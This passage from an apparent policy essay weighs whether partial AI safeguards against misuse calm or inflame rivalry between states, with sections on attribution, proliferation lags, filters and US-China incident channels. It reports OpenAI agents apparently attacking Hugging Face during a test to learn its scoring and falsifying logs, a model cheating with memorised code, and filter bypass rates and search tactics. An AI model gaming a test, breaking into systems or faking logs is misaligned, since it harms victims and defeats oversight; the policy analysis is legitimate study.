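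Further evidence could reverse this. If investigators found DNA orders and questions to AI models that terrorists were 30 times as likely as the rival state to have made, the probability that the rival was responsible would fall to about 2 per cent. RAND's measures for detecting misuse could supply such evidence. An attacker who tries several AI models and buys from several suppliers leaves traces that look harmless separately but form a pattern together, and no single company or country sees all of them. A government that develops only the laboratory side of attribution may therefore become more suspicious of its rivals.

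Accidents by AI systems raise the same problem. One example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the case and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, a motive that a victim would have been unlikely to guess.

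No country's armed forces were waiting for the answer. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry during a dispute over Taiwan, a week would have been a long time to wait. A developer can search its own records and will often identify its agents sooner than the victim could, but it has to look, admit what it found, and then be believed by the other government. Beijing would find it hard to check an American company's statement that its software had acted without orders, and a company covering for an intelligence service would say the same thing. Official channels for reporting incidents could help governments get this information sooner, but would help less in persuading them to believe it.

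People can also hide their location. Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users concealed their countries while asking Claude, its AI model, for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous, according to War on the Rocks. Someone trying to start a war between two other states could go further and pretend to be in one of them. Monitoring that accepts a user's apparent location without checking it would then aid the deception.

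Fast response makes up for some of these weaknesses, though it doesn't identify the attacker. A government that is keeping most of its patients alive is under less pressure to retaliate immediately, and slow attribution is good enough if leaders can wait for it.

### Surviving a rival's accident

Some of the pressure for a preventive strike comes from fear that a rival will lose control of its AI and harm everyone. A state that expects its partial safeguards to get it through such an accident has less to fear from the rival's project, and so less reason to attack it. This is an inference, since published work on preventive attack mostly discusses the balance of power.

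The earlier example of a state that considers sabotaging a rival's project shows when partial safeguards can make war less likely. The state loses 8 if it attempts sabotage, which succeeds half the time, and would lose 100 from either an accident or domination by the rival. The invented safeguards in the table are outbreak teams and network defences that prevent three-quarters of the harm from an accident.

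| What the state fears | Its protection | Expected loss from the project | Loss that sabotage would prevent | Is sabotage worth 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accident (40% chance) | None | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| An accident (40% chance) | Outbreak teams and network defences | 10 | 5 | No |
| An accident (20%) or domination (20%) | None | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| An accident (20%) or domination (20%) | Outbreak teams and network defences | 25 | 12.5 | Yes |

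Protection removes a state's reason for sabotage when the state fears only an accident. It isn't enough when half of the fear is of domination, because a vaccine can't protect a country's independence. Delaney's estimate of how China would react to American superintelligence was mainly about China losing its power. If he is right about Chinese thinking, better protection would weaken the case for sabotage without removing it.

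Whether partial safeguards make war less likely also depends on the kind of accident governments expect. An article in War on the Rocks calls bombing data centres unrealistic and destabilising, and attributes the idea to people who expect AI to invent a civilisation-ending virus. Its author thinks the near-term biological danger from AI resembles that from natural pandemics and older weapons programmes. A country could prepare for an accident of that size, but a government that expected an AI system able to defeat every army would still want to stop the project.

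In this argument, the safeguards protect the state that might attack, but the benefit goes largely to the owner of the AI project. The United States therefore stands to gain if China can contain an outbreak or a large cyberattack that began in an American laboratory. Few governments see a rival's public health system as a benefit to themselves. DiEuliis and Giordano, for example, suggest limiting adversaries' access to advanced gene-sequencing machines and high-containment laboratory equipment, so that they cannot use them to develop weapons. A country also needs that equipment to identify a new pathogen. Withholding it might slow a weapons programme, but would leave the rival more exposed to accidents elsewhere and more worried about them.

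Supporters of MAIM could object that a well-protected state would be less willing to sabotage a dangerous project, and that the project's owner would then race with less fear of interference. That is a real drawback if the threat of sabotage restrains anyone. If critics are right that sabotage would only cause delays, safeguards would remove little restraint, and it is better for rivals to be calm.

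The project's owner can help by making an accident less likely. But this reassures only foreigners who can see that the precautions exist and believe they work.

### Protection that crosses borders

A missile interceptor protects the territory beneath it, whereas an output filter on an AI model protects an attacker's intended victims wherever they live, because it denies him the model's help. When an American company's model refuses to help someone in Europe poison a city in Asia, the people of that city are safer, even though their government paid nothing for the filter and may not know about the refusal.

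The same is true of DNA suppliers that refuse dangerous orders, and largely true of outbreak control. RAND is mainly concerned with diseases that spread from person to person, which cross borders. The 1918 influenza virus infected about a third of the world's population and killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in under two years. A team that contained such an outbreak in its first city would protect every other country.

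A filter makes both rivals safer from terrorists at once, so neither gains an advantage over the other. It also does not weaken either state's ability to retaliate, so on strategic grounds alone it may be the least troubling safeguard. By contrast, one country can keep a network defence or a stock of vaccines for itself.

The filter is also one of the easiest safeguards to get round. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra explains that her team tested several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models were about as capable as frontier models, and removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) likewise concludes that even hardened commercial guardrails are insufficient. It adds that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional DNA screening.

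This limits how much a filter protects foreigners or anyone else. If nine out of ten equally capable models have good filters, an informed attacker will use the tenth. The missing filter weakens the protection but doesn't remove it. The other nine still stop careless or impulsive attackers, and they may leave a record of people who tried them first. Guerra also points out that getting information from a model is only one small step, since an attacker still has to obtain materials and then build, test and release the agent.

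A terrorist attack carried out with AI help could also give governments something new to quarrel over, even if investigators identified the attacker correctly. If a terrorist killed thousands of Americans with help from a Chinese open-weight model, some people in Washington would hold Beijing responsible for letting a company publish it. China could likewise blame the United States for an attack that used an American model.

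Countries share the benefits of response only when they choose to. RAND finds that several of its nine measures work less well if the United States acts alone, which is a practical reason to cooperate. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues worry about China's growing dominance in parts of the drug supply chain, including active ingredients and the materials used to make them. They want to move strategic production to the United States and selected partners.

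Ending American dependence on Chinese ingredients for medicines would be sensible insurance against a shortage in an ordinary pandemic. It would also make American medical defences more dependable in a war with China, which could otherwise cut off the ingredients. China now has some assurance that the United States would struggle to treat its population through a long conflict without Chinese supplies. Without that dependence, American hospitals and medicines would become more useful for damage limitation, and an outbreak programme that protected both countries would begin to look more like one that protects only the United States.

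## How does the spread of AI differ from the spread of nuclear weapons?

Cold War strategists could assume that only a few governments would ever have nuclear weapons. More than eighty years after the first nuclear test, nine states have them, and no terrorist group has built one. Dangerous AI capabilities are likely to spread much further and faster, which affects what a partial safeguard can do and how long it works.

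### From uranium to software

The main barrier to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large industrial plants to make. The basic physics has been public for decades. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI could lower the price of mass destruction, points out that even a builder with free expert help would have to pay for enrichment and large-scale manufacturing.

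A trained AI model is a set of files. Training it takes thousands of specialised chips, but copying it costs almost nothing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers who publish a model's parameters permanently lose the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. South Africa dismantled its few nuclear weapons around 1990, and inspectors later checked that it had. Nobody could delete every copy of a model stored on thousands of private computers, or check that they were all gone.

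Only governments have built nuclear weapons, and they have rarely wanted to share them. The leading AI developers are companies that sell access to as many customers as they can, and some give their models away. The skills that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers want. *AI and Cheap Weapons* gives the example of a model built for medical research that could also help someone make a biological weapon.

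Nuclear plants are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph them, and inspectors can measure the uranium that goes in and out. The data centres that train the most advanced models are just as conspicuous, but satellites cannot detect a person running a published model on a private computer. Inspectors could therefore monitor the training of the largest models, but could not find everyone who has a copy of a smaller one.

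### A fixed capability becomes cheap

The policy researcher Helen Toner explains why this matters for controls in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She starts from an argument common among people who worry about AI safety. They argue that AI is getting better at coding and science, and may eventually make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons. Enough people want to cause such harm that somebody will try, society can't reliably stop them, and a single attack could kill thousands or millions. They conclude that governments must keep dangerous models from spreading.

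Toner accepts all of this argument except its conclusion. She mainly criticises the nonproliferation policy of Hendrycks and colleagues, who also proposed MAIM. They want to keep dangerous models out of terrorists' hands indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing the models' parameters and adding technical safeguards.

She objects that the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. The table illustrates this with invented numbers: each year, the cost of training the best model triples and the cost of matching today's best model falls to a tenth.

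| Years from now | Training the best model of the day | Matching today's best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $3 billion | $100 million |
| 2 | $9 billion | $10 million |
| 3 | $27 billion | $1 million |

If a government controlled every training run that cost more than $500 million, it would always cover the most capable models of the day, known as the frontier. But within a year, it would miss anyone who copied today's best model. Toner therefore thinks controls are realistic for tracking the frontier, for example to know how close anyone is to AGI, but much less realistic for denying people a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Preventing terrorism means denying fixed capabilities, because a model that can help engineer smallpox doesn't become any safer when a better model appears.

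Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. Inspectors would begin by watching mines and enrichment plants, but would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but Toner thinks AI is developing this way.

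Toner still sees value in restriction because it gives governments time to prepare. She calls the period before frontier models' capabilities become widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which governments know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could help power and water companies rework their security, build the newest models into defensive software, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, and develop drugs that work against many pathogens. Toner, who says she is no expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, offers these as examples of the scale of effort needed.

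Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, and better forecasting lets defenders start preparing sooner. If tests give six months' warning that a capability is coming, and open models acquire it five months after frontier models do, defenders have eleven months to prepare instead of five.

Toner partly accepts the view that whoever has the most advanced models can always defend against last year's, but the defences still have to be installed, and many hospitals and water companies are slow to do so. She also admits that her strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive together, or if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking. She limits her argument to misuse, and is much less confident that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escape human control.

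### How long is the buffer?

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies. China decided to build one in 1955 and tested it in 1964. Pakistan began its programme in 1972 and did not test a bomb until 1998.

The equivalent lags in AI last months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch, makes the same comparison using only cyber tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds the date on which a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score.

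| Published | Estimate by | Ability measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days |

AISI gives a range because it used two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as a model from the previous November. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. On Epoch's general measure, the gap widened slightly over roughly the same period. Both changes are small and the tests differ, so neither trend is a good guide to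 next year.

A short lag can still mean a large gap in ability when the frontier is moving quickly. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber operations than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that the two institutes jointly found that Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

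Test scores can understate or overstate a model's ability. AISI did little to get the best out of the open models, so its results probably underestimate them slightly. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Zhipu's next model drew on memorised code in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that testers examined in one flaw-finding exercise, so it may be worse at finding flaws in code it has never seen. Irregular, the security company that ran the tests, had already seen closed models draw on memorised code.

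All these estimates start from the date of public release. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a government with access to an unreleased model could have a longer lead than the table suggests.

### A buffer in practice

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. The company gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in an Anthropic publication, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

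Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the model wrote complete exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. By that measure, the buffer lasted four to five months, somewhat less than Barry's estimate for the same model. Anthropic ran the comparison and has a commercial interest in stressing the danger of a competitor's free product, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cyber operations.

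There is some evidence that defenders used the time. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a summary of a study of 13 large American companies with access to Mythos Preview. They disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws when compared with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic had barred, but only about 40 per cent more when compared with large companies outside China. The smaller figure is probably more accurate because those companies are more similar to the 13, but Anthropic chose the 13, and the disclosed flaws may not have been repaired.

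Publishing a security fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, using fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, so anyone who has not updated is easier to attack until they do.

In October 2026 so many critical vulnerabilities came to light that people began to call it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been an open model from the start. He had expected cybercrime to grow faster, but not a collapse. He still largely believes this, though he is nervous about it and concedes that "fine" may understate the harm. He notes that finding a flaw is only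 one step in an attack, since a hacker with the Firefox exploit would still have to get the victim to visit a particular website. The record so far supports him, but it covers only a few months, and a state that had broken into a power grid would probably keep quiet about it.

### How fast do prices fall?

Toner writes that what once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. In August 2025, Epoch estimated a shorter lag, with models that fit on consumer graphics chips matching frontier performance within a year or less. Toner and Epoch may be measuring different things, because a small model can match a large one on standard tests and still do worse on long or unfamiliar tasks.

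Estimates of training computation vary more widely. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Six months later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher on Epoch's index with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored a little higher than either with about 11 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5. The apparent saving is therefore 86-fold or 11-fold, depending on which American model is compared with Kimi K2.5, and Epoch labels both American figures speculative.

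The true saving may also be smaller. A developer can train a model partly on the answers of somebody else's stronger model, a method called distillation, and its own computing bill then excludes much of the capability's original cost. The rate matters greatly for policy. In the earlier table, the cost of matching today's best model fell to $10 million after two years. If the cost fell threefold a year instead of tenfold, it would take just over four years to reach $10 million.

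Prices for using the models vary too:

- AISI estimates that one attempt at a simulated network attack costs $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far than Opus 4.5.
- Mediafax reports that another test, by the company Vals, put an attempt at $2 to $3 with a DeepSeek model that met 73 per cent of its objectives. A restricted OpenAI model met 81 per cent, at $17 to $46.
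- Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers used a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to build a Chrome exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. Epoch's Firefox exploits cost roughly $1,000 each.

The last two figures differ by a factor of about fifty because the researchers attacked different browsers with different models and starting information. A price for an exploit means little unless the exploit is specified. But a criminal gang could afford any of these exploits, while a similar sum would cover only a small part of the cost of an enrichment plant.

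### What stays scarce

Those who think the nuclear comparison still holds can point out that very few organisations can afford to compete at the frontier of AI. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud-computing companies were on course to spend $770 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. Epoch also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

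Running a free model still requires chips, so a terrorist group might run a handful of copies, while a government could run many thousands and search a whole country's software for flaws. The most advanced AI could therefore remain limited to a few states and companies, even as older models that are dangerous enough for terrorism spread to everyone. Toner agrees that export controls on chips are much more useful for limiting who can train frontier models than for stopping somebody with eight chips in a basement.

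Knowing how to do something is also different from being able to do it. AISI has found that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments, but a novice with such a model might still struggle in a laboratory.

A randomised trial published in 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. It assigned 153 participants to use either AI models or the internet alone for tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the main set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate from the pooled results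 was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but only about nine people completed the main set of tasks, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Developers have since released much stronger models. The results are also weak evidence about state laboratories or trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that the novices lacked.

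The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much those skills matter. It had plenty of money but failed with both botulinum toxin and anthrax, and its anthrax was a vaccine strain. *AI and Cheap Weapons* concludes that technical help would have made the cult's weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal. A good adviser might have noticed the wrong strain, but the claim is too strong, because the trial suggests that advice alone leaves most beginners stuck.

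In *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them*, Feldman and Feldman (2025) argue that the barriers to a biological attack are falling, though they accept that an attacker still needs DNA, a laboratory and a means of delivery. They are most concerned about models that design proteins. Many of these models are already open, and filters cannot reliably block their dangerous outputs because scientists often have to test a protein to learn whether it is harmful. Defenders also have a harder design problem than attackers, because a medicine must be effective, safe and possible to mass-produce.

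Biological weapons therefore spread less easily than cyberattacks but more easily than nuclear weapons, because they have a physical barrier, though a much lower one than uranium enrichment. A cyberattack needs little beyond software and a connection, so the ability to launch one can spread about as fast as the models do. The lag of four to seven months applies only to cyber abilities. AISI warns against applying it to other fields, and nobody has a comparable figure for biological weapons.

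### A lead measured in months

None of these sources studied how rival states would respond to each other's safeguards, so the consequences for stability are inferences.

A country that depends on better AI for its protection may not stay ahead for long. If a new model made American networks much harder to break into, Chinese defenders might have a similar tool within the year. An American leader would have to prepare and win a war in that time to exploit the advantage, and a Chinese leader who feared it could wait for it to disappear, which is much safer than attacking. China may not need to rely on other countries for such a tool. Raschka found that the best open model in December 2026 was Chinese and that the best American one was about three months behind it. The comparison with missile defence is weak in this respect, because a rival can download an open model but not a working set of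 interceptors.

But copying a model does not by itself protect a country. Hospitals and power companies take years to replace old equipment, and governments take years to build vaccine factories and train outbreak teams. A wealthy state could keep an advantage in these areas long after it had lost its lead in software, and the logic of missile defence would still apply to that advantage.

A brief lead in AI could also tempt a government to use its advantage before losing it. While the lead lasts, the same model can repair one country's networks and find ways into another's, which resembles the combination of strike weapons and interceptors that worried critics of missile defence. The Chinese government could see Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to American companies and bar Chinese ones in the same way, whatever the decision's purpose.

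Two things limit the danger. When an American company fixes a flaw in widely used software, Chinese users who install the update are safer too. Open models also help defenders who are shut out of restricted programmes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

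### When the filters stop working

An output filter on the best model keeps a dangerous capability from most attackers only until an open model has the same capability. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open model, in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios. The model refused none and completed only three, but that was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

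Once filters matter less, a government that wants to stay protected has to rely more on secure networks, detection and outbreak response. The spread of AI therefore pushes governments from filters, which rivals have least reason to fear, towards safeguards that more closely resemble missile defence. Of all the differences from the nuclear case, this one probably gives the most reason to worry that partial safeguards destabilise relations between rival states.

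American policy may speed up the shift. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models does not yet cover open models.

### Many attackers, few of whom fear retaliation

Suppose that each of nine nuclear-armed states has a 0.1 per cent chance of launching a catastrophic attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is just under 1 per cent. Now suppose that a cheap capability reaches 10,000 groups and individuals, each with a 0.01 per cent chance of using it successfully. The chance of at least one successful attack is 63 per cent. If partial safeguards halved each attacker's chance of success, the overall chance would fall to 39 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that attackers act independently, but it shows why the number of potential attackers can matter more than how dangerous each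 one is.

The threat of retaliation restrains states because their leaders have territory, armies and lives to lose. It does little against a small group that hides its identity or wants to die. During the Cold War, each superpower could leave its cities undefended because it expected to deter the other, and the ABM Treaty depended on that expectation. A government facing thousands of possible attackers it cannot deter needs some protection, even if a rival dislikes it, and the rival needs the same protection. Each side can therefore see a believable peaceful reason for the other's defences, which was often missing with missile defence.

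As AI makes large cyberattacks cheaper, a country without nuclear weapons might come to rely on them to deter a much stronger neighbour. Safeguards weaken such a threat far more than they weaken a large nuclear arsenal, so a great power that builds network defences against criminals and terrorists could unintentionally remove a small state's only deterrent. American interceptors intended to stop North Korean missiles posed much the same problem for China. The small state might use its cyber weapons early in a crisis, while they still worked, or decide that it needed a nuclear bomb.

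## What could make one state's safeguards less threatening to another?

A government cannot promise that its safeguards against terrorists would be useless in a war, but it can try to make them less alarming to rivals. Proposals range from a hotline for reporting accidents, which is the least demanding, to having a country give up some control over its own weapons. Apart from the hotline, these ideas come from the Cold War or from writing about AI-enabled dominance, so we can only infer how they would apply to filters, outbreak teams and network defences.

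### A line for reporting accidents

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, but the talks went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two governments still agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed both governments.

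Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China and the United States discussed AI as part of their trade negotiations in September 2026. Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next meeting would take place by November.

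In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the arrangement as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control because it has no means of enforcement or verification. Such measures are voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate.

An incident channel is of little use unless both sides know when to use it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" could be a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, expects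 the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Chan's threshold could exclude a case in which a response team pursued a runaway AI system through Chinese computers and looked like an attacker, but did no serious harm. A useful definition would cover the response as well as the accident. Participants in an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Beijing's Tsinghua University have proposed a hotline and shared definitions, which would let officials settle such questions before an emergency.

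People close to the Chinese negotiators wanted the November round to cover how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly. According to 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, they also wanted it to settle what would happen if a government failed to report an incident, which would go well beyond a voluntary measure.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) reports that Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control and that Trump refused worldwide regulation. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

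The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) includes only a general line about guarding against AI's risks and keeping it under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dates the next round of the AI dialogue to 27 November, but no public account of that round's results seems to exist.

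Even a channel that works can carry lies. Suppose an American company's agent enters a Chinese ministry's network, and Chinese officials put the chance that this was deliberate at 30 per cent. Washington then calls to explain that it was an accident. If an innocent government would make that call nine times in ten and an attacker six times in ten, the call should lower the estimate only to 22 per cent. Now suppose Washington also hands over the agent's records, and that an innocent government could produce convincing records eight times in ten but an attacker only once in ten. On the records alone, the estimate would fall from 30 to about 5 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.)

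A call made before the victim notices anything would also be persuasive, because an attacker would rarely expose its own operation. But records can mislead even when the government passing them on is honest. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents who broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

The channel needs the agreement of both governments and, in practice, the help of their AI companies. Triolo points out that each country would first need rules requiring its major developers to report serious incidents. A government that hid an incident would be caught only if the victim traced the intrusion. The main objection is that the channel may fail when relations are at their worst. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

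### Giving a rival the same protection

Sharing safeguards requires more cooperation than a phone call. The closest thing to an official proposal is a remark by Bessent in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would share testing methods but would not give either country the other's filters or network defences.

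One precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. American officials described the idea publicly in the early 1960s, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to fit similar locks. Neither country wanted a rogue officer to start a war, so both stood to gain from the locks. The disclosure posed little risk to the United States, because a good lock stays secure even when an enemy understands how it works, as long as the codes remain secret.

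Sharing the hardware was harder. After September 2001, American officials reportedly considered offering such locks to Pakistan but decided against it, partly because the devices could reveal too much about American weapons. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their bombs. The precedent therefore supports explaining how a safeguard works more than it supports handing one over.

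An output filter is less suitable for sharing than a lock, because an attacker with a copy can search it for mistakes. Suppose each attempt to get round a filter has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, and the developer closes a user's account after 20 attempts. The user then has about a 2 per cent chance of getting through. Someone with a copy could make 5,000 attempts in private, with a more than 99 per cent chance of finding wording that works, and then use that wording on the real service.

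Sharing test methods or outbreak data can also reveal a state's weaknesses. If an American test of a model has no questions about one route to a pathogen, Chinese specialists might infer that American defenders have overlooked it. Outbreak data can show which regions are slow to report an unusual disease and which infections diagnostic tests miss. Governments could reveal less by sharing confirmed cases promptly while keeping the details of their sensors private, although the recipient would then have to take more on trust.

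A tool that finds software flaws is the hardest to share, because the recipient can use it to attack. Sharing the fixes is safer, provided most American operators have had time to install them first.

President Reagan offered to share his missile shield with the Soviet Union. At Reykjavik in 1986, Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, since the United States would not share even milking machines. With AI, a Chinese official might likewise reasonably doubt that the United States would share its best defensive software, given that the US Commerce Department introduced new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

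Equal protection would not always improve stability. In the earlier calculation, Canavan's index gave the most worrying result when both rivals had partial missile defences, so sharing interceptors would have reduced stability. Sharing is safer for protection that works equally well whoever starts a war, such as software updates and routine disease surveillance.

A safeguard can also benefit both countries when they face the same outside threat. The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958 and donated large amounts of vaccine, and the United States later became one of the campaign's main supporters. The campaign eradicated the disease, but Soviet support for it revealed little about Soviet intentions, because Soviet military scientists were developing the virus as a weapon during the same years.

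Sharing outbreak data requires agreement between health ministries, and often the consent of local officials who would rather hide bad news. A concealed epidemic may be discovered when infected travellers reach other countries, but if a government shared a weakened version of a filter or withheld its best test questions, the recipient might never know. The main objection to sharing safeguards is that a rival could use what it learned to plan an attack. This objection is stronger for working tools than for general methods.

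### Proving restraint

Communication and sharing do not address a rival's fear of what a much stronger country might do later. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could show that it would not threaten another country's survival even if AI gave it the power to do so, a strategy they call restraint. They write about powerful AI in general rather than partial safeguards, but a country that had become much harder to hurt would face a milder version of the same problem.

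One approach is a costly signal, an action that makes a state's intentions more believable because the state gives something up or risks losing it. A state can make a public promise that would damage its reputation only if broken. It can spend money, at once or over many years, that it can't recover whatever it does later. Or it can accept a loss now that it can recover only by behaving as promised.

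A large shift in power weakens these signals of peaceful intent because it raises the reward for breaking a promise. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 100, and it can avoid the war only by paying for a signal. A peaceful American government would pay up to 100. An aggressive government that also expected to gain 1,000 by dominating its rivals would pay up to 1,100. Rivals therefore cannot tell the two governments apart by what they spend in advance, and the aggressive one may find the spending easier to justify.

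A penalty that applies only if a government breaks its promise works better, but in this example it has to exceed 1,000. If the government would gain only 50 from aggression, lost trade and damaged alliances might be a large enough penalty.

In an example that Patell and Guest take from the political scientist Quek, building bomb shelters signals a willingness to go to war. The government pays for the shelters upfront and recovers part of the cost if it fights, because fewer of its people die. Outbreak teams and stronger power grids could send a similar signal, but a weaker one, because they are also useful in peacetime for limiting natural epidemics and crime. To signal restraint, a government would instead need to spend money that it recovers by staying at peace.

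Several of the milder measures would need no new technology. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave, or give Congress a larger say over first strikes. But a rival would have trouble checking how models behaved in secret programmes. Patell and Guest also warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons, though meant to reassure, could cause alarm by suggesting that such weapons were close.

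Partial reassurance can be enough to prevent a war. Suppose a rival would lose 100 in a preventive war and 1,000 under American domination. It prefers war only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 10 per cent. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get one, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to dominate others, the combined chance is 15 per cent, so it prefers war. If reassurance halves the last figure to 30 per cent, the combined chance falls to 7.5 per cent and the rival prefers to wait. Patell and Guest's case for restraint depends largely on this kind of uncertainty.

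#### Assets held by a third party

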